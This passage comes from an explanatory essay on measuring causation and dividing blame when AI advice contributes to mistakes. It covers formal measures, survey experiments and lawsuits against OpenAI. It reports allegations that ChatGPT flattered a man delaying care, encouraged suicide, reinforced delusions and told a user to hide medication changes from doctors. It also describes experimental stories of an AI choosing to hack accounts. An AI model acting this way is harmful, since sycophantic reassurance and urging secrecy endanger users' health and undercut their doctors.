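Watson and Beckers answer this kind of objection by arguing that the rule often needs only an upper limit on harm. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. With λ at 2, the treatment passes if it harms fewer than 14%. The trial alone puts the upper limit on harm at 21%, and adding their invented observational records lowers it to 16%. They can show that the treatment passes only by also assuming that it never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, which brings the limit to 11.5%.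 This answers the charge that the rule is useless, but it depends on an assumption that data can refute but never confirm.

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection concerns choices among several treatments. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

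| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively drug-resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. The doctor can avoid this cycle by giving each outcome a value and comparing the average for each treatment.

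The example is a strong objection to counting how many people gain and lose, but a weaker one to caring about harm. The count treats avoiding side effects as equal to avoiding death, whereas a defender of caring about harm can weight harms by their size. The circle also depends on changing the comparator at every step. If the doctor compares both antibiotics with no treatment, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment and weak ones do worse, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of comparator. Decisions that are simply right or wrong can't produce such a circle, though choices between staying at home, seeing a doctor and calling an ambulance could.

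People still disagree about whether a mistake that advice causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, and no trial can settle that. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot doesn't know whether it would lead her into a mistake or save her from one. She presumably just wants the lowest chance of a serious mistake, so the average effect on people like her seems the better guide. Giving extra weight to the mistakes that advice causes makes more sense for whoever supplies it.

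Someone can reject the rule and still use the probability of necessity for past mistakes. The statistician Philip Dawid and his colleague Stephen Senn have defended treating patients according to the average effect, and Dawid also helped Murtas and colleagues derive their limits on that probability.

### If the choice was partly chance

Everything so far assumes that each person would have made one fixed decision without the advice, but people may be less predictable. Someone who doesn't know the colour of a football kit might guess red today and blue tomorrow, and a man torn about going to hospital might go or stay depending on a passing mood.

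Watson and Beckers work out what happens when some of this variation is pure chance, which no further facts about the person could explain. The limits from the randomised experiment do not change, so the range for the film questions is still 54% to 68%, but the assumptions that narrow it take on a different meaning.

Suppose the advice raises everyone's chance of error from 50% to 60%, and whether a person would err with the advice is independent of whether they would err without it. Then 30% of people would err only with the advice (0.6 × 0.5), and 20% would err only without it (0.4 × 0.5). For that 20%, the advice prevents an error by luck, even though it makes everyone more likely to err. To rule this out, we would have to assume that each person is either certain to err with the advice or certain not to err without it.

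Under the milder assumption that the advice never lowers anyone's chance of error, the lower limit is no longer the exact answer. Watson and Beckers' formula then puts the probability of necessity for the film questions between 54% and 65%. If people had no hidden differences, so that everyone faced the same chances, it would be 59.5%, the share of answers that were not wrong without AI, because knowing that someone erred with the AI would not help predict how she would have done without it.

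That last case shows a weakness in the measure. Suppose the man with double vision had a 50% chance of staying at home without ChatGPT, and that which he did was otherwise pure chance. If the reply raised this to 80% and he stayed, the probability that he would otherwise have gone to hospital is 50%. It is also 50% if the reply had no effect on him, because the outcome was random and could have been different without the reply. The probability of necessity therefore doesn't distinguish the two replies, but the rise in his chance of staying at home does, since it is 30 points for the first and zero for the second.

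## Dividing responsibility between the adviser and the person who decides

Whether someone would have made the same mistake without the advice does not always settle who is responsible for it. Suppose a woman with a worrying symptom asks two chatbots whether it can wait until Monday, and both wrongly tell her yes. She wants to stay at home, so if only one had reassured her, she would have listened to that one. Neither reply was necessary for her mistake, so neither was a but-for cause of it, although two correct replies would have sent her to hospital.

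Suppose an AI tool suggests the wrong dose of a drug, and a doctor prescribes it without the routine check that would have caught the error. The wrong suggestion and the skipped check are both but-for causes of the harm, because either a correct suggestion or a check would have prevented it. The doctor and the company that made the tool can each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the harm.

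Under the but-for test, neither chatbot's reply counts as a cause, and the test can't be used to divide responsibility for the unchecked dose. Researchers have proposed several measures intended to do better. A chatbot can't pay compensation, so in practice its maker or supplier would bear any responsibility these measures assign to it.

### Causes that made no difference

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Under their definition, a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either in the real situation or in a suitably altered one.

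For the two chatbots, let *A* be 1 if the first chatbot reassures the woman and 0 if it warns her. Let *B* be the same for the second chatbot, and let *H* be 1 if she stays at home. Since one reassurance is enough,

*H* = max(*A*, *B*)

In reality *A* and *B* are both 1. Changing *A* to 0 leaves *H* at 1, which is why the but-for test fails. But if we first set *B* to 0, then *H* is 1 when *A* is 1 and 0 when *A* is 0. The first chatbot's reassurance is therefore a cause of her staying at home, and by the same argument so is the second's. For the unchecked dose, let *S* be 1 if the suggestion is wrong and *N* be 1 if nobody checks it. Then

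harm = min(*S*, *N*)

Changing either factor prevents the harm, so both are causes without any alteration.

Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes alterations that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome, because otherwise too many things would count as causes. They use a legal example in which two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down, and fire B would have done so a little later. If we could remove fire A, whether the house burned would depend on fire B, and fire B would count as a cause of damage it never did. Similarly, if the woman reads the first chatbot's reassurance and never opens the second, the first chatbot caused her to stay at home, even though the second would also have misled her.

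Advice can therefore be an actual cause of errors even if it made no difference to their number. The chatbot in an earlier example added no errors compared with a search engine that repeated its mistake, but it was still the actual cause of the errors made by people who relied on it.

In the first puzzle experiment, wrong advice added only about 143 errors for every 421 times that people followed it. But when someone copied the chatbot's answer without trying the puzzle, the chatbot caused the error, even if she would have gone wrong on her own. It could therefore have caused anywhere from about 143 to all of the 421 errors, depending on how many people copied.

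A drawback of the definition is that its verdicts depend on how someone chooses to describe the situation. Halpern and Pearl accept this and think people should argue about which description is best. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposed a stricter version, in which we may hold other factors at their real values but not change them. Under this version, the two chatbots' replies together are the cause of the woman's mistake, and each is only part of a cause. But if the description also includes whether she relied on the first reply, the second or both, each reply becomes a full cause again. Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether one chatbot's reply was a cause.

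### Degrees of responsibility

As Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a lightning strike and a dropped match are both causes of a forest fire whether either would have been enough or both were needed. To tell such cases apart, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

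For the two chatbots, one reply would have to change before the other mattered, so *k* is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. For the unchecked dose, *k* is 0 for both the suggestion and the missing check, so each has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of a single whole, since they add up to 2 for the unchecked dose. They also shrink as more chatbots make the same mistake. If ten had reassured the woman, each would have a degree of only 1/10.

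The measure assigns a lot of responsibility to the person who decides. If the woman had ignored both chatbots, she would have gone to hospital without anything else having to change, so her decision to believe them has a degree of 1. The same is true of anyone free to reject advice, however persuasive it was. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it.

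They add a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

We can also calculate blame from what is known after the event. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose spraying raises his neighbour's risk of a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying was responsible, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, and he might owe $100 of the $300 that the cold costs. The degree of blame equals the probability of necessity if spraying never prevents a cold. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that raises the number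 of errors from 200 to 260 and never prevents one would have a 23% degree of blame for each of the 260 errors. If the company paid 23% of every loss, it would pay for 60 losses in total, the number the chatbot added.

### What each side could expect

Someone can cause harm without deserving blame for it, if they had no way of knowing or if avoiding it would have cost too much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build both excuses into a measure of blameworthiness. It compares what someone did with each alternative they had:

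blameworthiness = (rise in the probability of the bad outcome) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The probabilities are taken from before the act, and the final figure is the highest that any alternative gives. The larger *N* is, the less costs count as an excuse.

Suppose a developer expects 26% of users with a certain symptom to wrongly stay home after reading its chatbot's reply. Adding a warning would cut this to 12% and cost 10 units. Having a nurse check every reply would cut it to 8% and cost 60 units.

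| Alternative | Rise in probability | Blameworthiness if *N* = 100 | Blameworthiness if *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Have a nurse check | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.169 |

The developer's main failing is leaving out the warning when *N* is 100 and not hiring nurses when *N* is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the size of *N* is somewhat subjective, so people can use the formula to find where they disagree about cost, but not to settle the disagreement.

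The probabilities can be the ones a person should have had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. They judge him by what he would have believed if he had read them. A developer that never tested its chatbot on emergencies could not excuse itself by saying it expected good advice. The same standard applies to users. The man with double vision had his own suspicion and his specialist's instructions, so he had more reason than most people to doubt a reassuring reply.

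Blameworthiness is a judgement about an act, so the developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.126 whether a particular user was misled, would have stayed at home anyway or went to hospital. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

The measure can also assign no blame to people who are responsible. Suppose the developers of the two chatbots each know that the other's chatbot will reassure the woman. Neither can lower the chance that she stays at home by changing only its own chatbot, so the formula gives both a blameworthiness of zero. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) illustrates the same problem with two assassins whose bullets hit a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim, but both are clearly responsible. Beckers proposes that people should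 minimise the probability of the bad outcome and, where possible, also the probability that they cause it. Both developers fail the second requirement, since each could have made sure that its own chatbot gave correct advice.

### Dividing blame into shares

Another solution is to blame the group first and then divide the blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who will wipe out the fish in a lake if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each has almost no blame individually, but the group may have a great deal, depending on how hard it would have been to coordinate.

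To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. It adds people to the group one at a time, records how much the blame rises with each person, and averages over every possible order. For a developer and a user, there are only two orders:

developer's share = ½ × (blame of the developer alone) + ½ × (blame of both − blame of the user alone)

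Suppose that, ignoring costs, the developer could have cut the chance of a mistake by 30 percentage points by adding a warning, the user could have cut it by 20 by getting a second opinion, and both together would have cut it by 40. The developer's share is then ½ × 30 + ½ × (40 − 20) = 25 points and the user's is ½ × 20 + ½ × (40 − 30) = 15, so the developer bears five-eighths of the blame.

The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, they must not depend on anyone's name, and someone who adds more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share. A person's share also depends on how costly it would have been to act differently. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a committee that fails to pass a bill, two members differ only in the cost of changing their vote. The member with the lower cost gets a share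 of 0.120 and the other 0.073, out of a group total of about 0.39 in each case. Similarly, a user who could have checked the advice with a quick phone call would bear more blame than one who would have lost a day's wages by checking.

If everyone knew the facts and could have acted differently at no cost, the measures would compare as follows.

| | Two chatbots, either enough | Wrong dose and missing check, both needed |
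|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Neither | Both |
| Actual causes (Halpern and Pearl) | Both | Both |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value suits problems such as splitting a bill, because the shares add up to the whole. But it is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show that the doctor could have prevented the harm alone and neither chatbot could. Some philosophers also doubt that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each.

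### Errors that a human would have made anyway

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a measure specifically for people working with AI. They compare the combined system with a human working alone:

blame = discount × (error rate with AI − error rate of a human alone)

The AI's blame is the increase in the error rate, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1 when the AI saves time or money. If the AI lowers the error rate, the blame is zero. A chatbot that raises errors from 20% to 26% would have a blame of 0.06, or 0.048 with a discount of 0.8. But the chatbot that misled 56 people and corrected 96 would have no blame, even for the 56, so the measure is better suited to judging the decision to introduce an AI than to judging a single mistake.

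Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use a separate rule for individual mistakes. They have in mind a system in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it is not. An error is avoidable if a human working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise.

| Kind of error | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and the designer of the flagging system | 73 |
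| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and the designer of the flagging system | 83 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |

The numbers come from a test on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, in which a weak image-recognition model played the AI and a stronger one played the human. Because no doctor took part, the test illustrates the rule but is not evidence about how doctors and AI share errors.

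Most surprisingly, the rule holds the AI responsible for the 83 errors that it didn't flag and that the stronger model would also have made. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that this may seem odd, because flagging those errors would have changed nothing, but they argue that a responsible AI should always assume that asking a human might help.

That reply covers what the AI's designers should have expected, but Beckers argues that responsibility also requires causation. Actual causation can meet that requirement, because the AI's diagnosis was the one used and the human's error never happened, much as fire B never reached a standing house. The designers also had good reason to expect that flagging would help, since it would have prevented 73 of the 156 errors that the AI did not flag. The rule is therefore defensible as a judgement about who made the error, but it does not show that the AI left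 patients worse off when the human would have given them the same wrong diagnosis.

The rule also has a loophole, because a company could escape most of its responsibility for inevitable errors by making its AI flag everything. If the designers made the AI flag all 83 cases, every one would still end in an error, but the responsibility would pass to the human.

The rule has a more basic problem when an AI only advises. A human then makes every decision, and an avoidable error is one that the advice misled the human into making. Taken literally, the rule puts all the responsibility for such errors on the AI and its designers, and none on the person who accepted the advice. That made sense when no human saw the X-rays, but it is too lenient toward a doctor who skips a routine check.

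Qi, Schölkopf and Jin give two weak reasons for rejecting Shapley shares. The first is that whoever contributes more to a task may get more blame. But Friedenberg and Halpern divide blame by how far each party could have prevented the bad outcome, not by how much work it did. The second is that earlier measures use real-world probabilities instead of the standards an AI should meet. But Friedenberg and Halpern, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, explicitly allow probabilities based on what someone ought to have believed.

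### How people assign blame

People do not follow any of these formulas closely. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado describe five experiments in which British and American participants read stories about a person and an AI that both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

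| Story | AI as cause | Person as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack accounts, and it does | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Person asks AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI tells person to hack accounts, and they do | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI tells person to make money, and they choose to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When a person or an AI gave the order to hack and the other carried it out, participants held the person more responsible in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. When one asked only for money and the other chose the crime, participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime.

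The but-for test doesn't fully explain these judgements. In the first story, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the person (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22), but they rated the person as much more of a cause. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give both a degree of responsibility of 1.

The way a story describes those involved also affects the ratings. When the AI chose the crime, describing the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carries out actions, cut the person's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the person had done exactly the same thing. In another experiment, adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. Participants rated that developer at about 82 as a cause, compared with 73 for the AI. How a company describes its product could therefore affect how much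 people blame its users.

The third story is the closest to advice, because the AI recommends something specific and the person does it. But hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong, whereas someone who stays at home after a reassuring reply may not know she is making a mistake, so people would probably blame her less and the AI more. The earlier findings that Carro and Lagnado review also vary with the setting. For example, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, but judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

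### Does a free choice break the chain?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation. In one of their examples, which Chockler and Halpern discuss, a man throws a lit cigarette into the undergrowth near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, a second man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. On Hart and Honoré's view, only the second man caused the forest fire. By analogy, an adviser would not be a cause of what someone freely chooses to do with the advice.

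Chockler and Halpern disagree. They treat a free choice as one more factor, which doesn't cancel the factors that led to it. If the second man would have started a fire anyway, the first man's cigarette was not a cause of the forest fire. But if he acted only because he saw the small fire from the cigarette, both men caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern give the first man a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, though by their own formula it should apparently be 1, since there would have been no forest fire without his cigarette.

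The argument for a break in the causal chain is strongest when people understand what they are choosing. If an adult reads that her symptoms could mean a stroke and stays at home because she would rather take the risk, she has made her own decision, and it would be strange to hold the chatbot responsible for it. A person who believes a false reassurance also chooses freely, but unlike the man with the oil, she does not understand what she is choosing, because the adviser has misinformed her. Even someone who accepts Hart and Honoré's view about the oil could therefore hold the adviser responsible for misleading her.

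The man with double vision falls somewhere in between. His choice was better informed than most, but the reply addressed the very point he was unsure about and made the milder explanation seem more likely.

The idea of a break in the chain also seems to assume that if the person who decides is fully responsible, no responsibility is left for the adviser. That follows only if responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided. For the unchecked dose, the doctor and the tool each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the doctor's failure to check does not make the suggestion any less wrong. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments also seem to have shared out responsibility without treating the person's choice as a break. They still gave the AI 57 out of 100 for blame when a person freely carried out its order to commit a crime.

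A company might try to make every choice an informed one by warning users that its chatbot can make mistakes, but such a general warning doesn't identify which replies are wrong. In the fund experiment, investors who learned that the bank behind the chatbot had an interest in their choice followed its bad advice as often as those who did not. If a general warning were enough to break the causal chain between the advice and the harm, it could shift responsibility from the company to its users without preventing any mistakes.

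## What courts and regulators need to know about causation

Someone who sues over AI advice must prove that the company did something wrong, or supplied a defective product, and that this caused an injury. Judges and juries must reach a verdict even if nobody can be sure what the person would have done without the advice. Many chatbot lawsuits are in California, so its law is a useful example.

### The steps from advice to legal cause

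Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. They normally imagine the same chatbot without the company's alleged wrongdoing, rather than a world without the chatbot. If a user claims that the chatbot lacked a reasonable safeguard, the court asks whether the harm would still have happened with the safeguard in place. If she claims that the company should have warned her, the court asks whether it would still have happened with the warning.

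The outcome of a case can depend on what the chatbot's advice is compared with. In the example of 1,000 people, 260 err with the chatbot, 200 with no advice and 120 with correct advice. The probability of necessity is at least 23% compared with no advice, but at least 54% compared with correct advice. A court wouldn't expect a chatbot to be perfect, so the figure it needs may lie between these two. Most of the experiments described earlier compare a chatbot with no advice or with other sources, rather than with a safer version of the same chatbot.

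California juries decide whether a company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it (the "but-for" test). The main exception is for separate causes that were each enough to produce the harm. For example, two chatbots that reassured the same woman could both be legal causes if either one's reassurance would have been enough on its own.

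A claimant usually has to show that the company could have foreseen this general kind of harm, though not the exact sequence of events. Tests of the chatbot's advice are the best evidence of this. A company that knows its health tool underestimates the urgency of half the emergencies in a test can hardly call a delayed hospital visit unforeseeable. A crime is harder to foresee. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

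A later act by the user or someone else can break the chain of causation if it was extraordinary enough. The rate at which people follow wrong advice helps show whether following it was extraordinary, though it is a poor measure of how many people the advice misleads. If most people who consult a chatbot accept its wrong answer, accepting it is an ordinary response and unlikely to break the chain. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers from using the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault.

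If the user was careless too, a California jury gives each side a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the compensation by the user's share. In Florida, a claimant who is more than half at fault gets nothing in most negligence cases. Experiments can show how much difference ordinary care would have made. Even with payment and feedback, when people in the third puzzle experiment consulted the chatbot, they followed wrong advice 58% of the time. A jury might conclude that a careful person could easily have made the same mistake.

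Finally, causation must be more likely than not, and a chain of events can fall short of that even when each step is likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a safer chatbot would have told a man to go to hospital, a 70% chance that he would then have gone, and a 70% chance that doctors would then have prevented his injury. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%, which is below 50%, so his claim should fail.

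| Legal step | Most useful estimate |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | Probability of necessity, compared with the same chatbot without the alleged fault |
| Substantial factor | The same, plus whether another cause would have been enough |
| Foreseeability | How often the chatbot gave dangerous replies in earlier tests |
| Intervening acts | How often people follow such replies |
| Shared fault | How often reasonably careful people catch the error |
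| More likely than not | The chance that every link in the chain holds |

### Using group statistics to prove one case

Suppose a good experiment shows that 54% of people who made a certain mistake with a chatbot would have avoided it with a safer one. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such a figure could prove one claimant's case. The argument that it could is that 54% meets the standard of "more likely than not", and a court that ruled for every such claimant would be right more often than wrong.

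In the usual counterexample, an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian on a street where one company runs 80% of the buses. Most people think it would be wrong to hold that company liable on this figure alone, although they might accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. One explanation is that the witness would probably have said something different if the bus had belonged to another company, while the 80% figure would have stayed the same. Similarly, the 54% figure is the same for a woman the chatbot misled as for one who would have stayed at home anyway.

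In 1995 a federal appeals court applied California law to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The court required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, but said a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual.

Evidence about the individual case can matter more than the group figure. Suppose a chatbot misled 60 of the 260 people who erred while using it, and prevented no errors. On the group figure alone, each of the 260 has a 23% chance of having been misled. Now suppose that 36 of the 60 had told the chatbot, before it gave any advice, that they were about to leave for hospital, and that 20 of the other 200 had too. The chatbot misled 36 of these 56 people (64%), but only 24 of the remaining 204 (12%). Such a statement in a chat log could therefore turn a weak claim into a good one, but courts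 would need group data to judge how much weight to give it.

The all-or-nothing standard can also make a company pay for too many mistakes or too few. If its advice caused 54% of 10,000 similar mistakes, the company would pay for all 10,000 instead of the 5,400 it caused. It would pay for none if its advice caused 45%, or 4,500 mistakes. Paying everyone the matching percentage of their loss would get the total right, but it would underpay the people the advice misled and compensate others for losses the advice didn't cause.

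Some courts already award partial compensation in special cases. Massachusetts lets patients claim for a lost chance of recovery after medical malpractice, even if the chance was below 50%, but a California appeals court rejected that approach in 1991. California's Supreme Court did allow women injured by the drug DES to claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. In that case, the uncertainty was about which company had made the pills, not whether the pills had caused the injury.

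### The ChatGPT cases

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the suit calls for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. Each safeguard requires a separate comparison between what happened and what would have happened with that safeguard in place. A court might find, for example, that parental controls would have saved Adam but that an age check would not.

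In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It pointed to suicidal thoughts that began before he used ChatGPT, said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and blamed his misuse of the product. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway, but they don't show that he would have died without the chatbot. OpenAI may argue that the suicide itself broke the chain of causation. Courts have often held this in other cases, with exceptions.

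In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination makes it easier to share evidence about what OpenAI knew and how it tested GPT-4o, but evidence about what each person would otherwise have done will differ from case to case.

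A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, so they must still prove causation but not that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the companion chatbot Character.AI as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features.

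National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a further difficulty for claimants, who often try to prove a design defect by describing a feasible safer design. Nobody can trace a chatbot's reply to a particular line of programming, so it is hard to tell from the code alone which change would have prevented the reply, though experiments with the model might show this.

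A separate federal case, *Lyons*, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a state suit over the mother's death. He reasoned partly that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The same conversations could therefore lead to liability for one death and not the other.

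These rulings concern where and how the cases will proceed. They don't decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

### Delayed care and a medication taper

Two other suits involve something closer to ordinary advice. The first is the former pastor's claim mentioned at the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes it as reportedly the first to allege harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, which is doubtful because Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a claim from two months earlier that also alleges personally tailored medical advice.

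Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives pastor Scott Winters's account, which no court has tested. Winters, who was 55 when he sued, began having dizzy spells in June 2025. On 8 June he had to stop mid-sermon, and emergency workers told him he seemed stable. He spent the next weeks mostly in a recliner, following a recovery plan from ChatGPT. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his approach "incredibly brave". Hours before he collapsed on 13 July, it described tenderness in his groin as "very likely another minor piece of the long story". He had large blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

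His lawyers claim that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his injury. Their account contains evidence on both sides of the but-for question. His family and church were urging him to get help, and he called an ambulance himself when his symptoms became severe, so he might have sought care earlier without the reassurance. But he had felt for years that doctors dismissed his symptoms, and the emergency workers had just reassured him, so he might also have delayed without it.

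Winters might have stayed in the recliner even without ChatGPT's plan, because he was often too dizzy to move around. His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, the weeks in the recliner can't have caused those first clots, although they may have led to larger ones. The claim about delay would then be stronger than the claim about immobility, because a hospital might have found the small clots in June.

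Winters's own history could help show whether he would have sought care in June 2025 if ChatGPT had told him to. In October 2024, it told him to see a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, and his lawyers say such reminders became rarer as he used it more. If records show he booked appointments after the early reminders, he would probably have responded to another one in June 2025, but if he ignored them, the missing reminders probably made less difference.

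An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. This statement may matter for shared fault, but it doesn't establish whether Winters would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT's advice.

The second suit concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off her anti-seizure medicine. They say she reduced her dose to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

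A court would need to know whether the engineer had already decided to stop the medicine. If she had, it would have to compare the tapering schedule with what she would have done without it. She might have stopped suddenly, asked her doctor or changed her mind. The court would also need medical evidence that the taper caused her death. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that her doctors should have stepped in.

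Advice can also affect how far someone goes with an existing plan. In a suit described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer Nippon alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" a woman's desire to challenge a settlement. That wording suggests she already wanted to. But she allegedly filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, and she might have filed far fewer without it. If so, ChatGPT could be a but-for cause of much of Nippon's legal bill, even if it didn't cause her decision to challenge the settlement.

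### The European Union's new rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a claimant may not need to prove every link in the causal chain. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A substantial update can bring an older system under the new rules.

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps them do so. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

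Second, a court must presume the causal link if the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind typical of it. An untreated stroke might qualify if the defect was that a chatbot failed to recognise strokes. A court must also presume the link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. If nobody can tell what the claimant would have done without the defect, she generally loses in the United States, but the company would lose where a presumption applies.

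It is less clear that the directive covers bad advice. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong reply is like the column, and a claimant could answer that the defect is in the software that produced the reply. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost money on bad pension advice.

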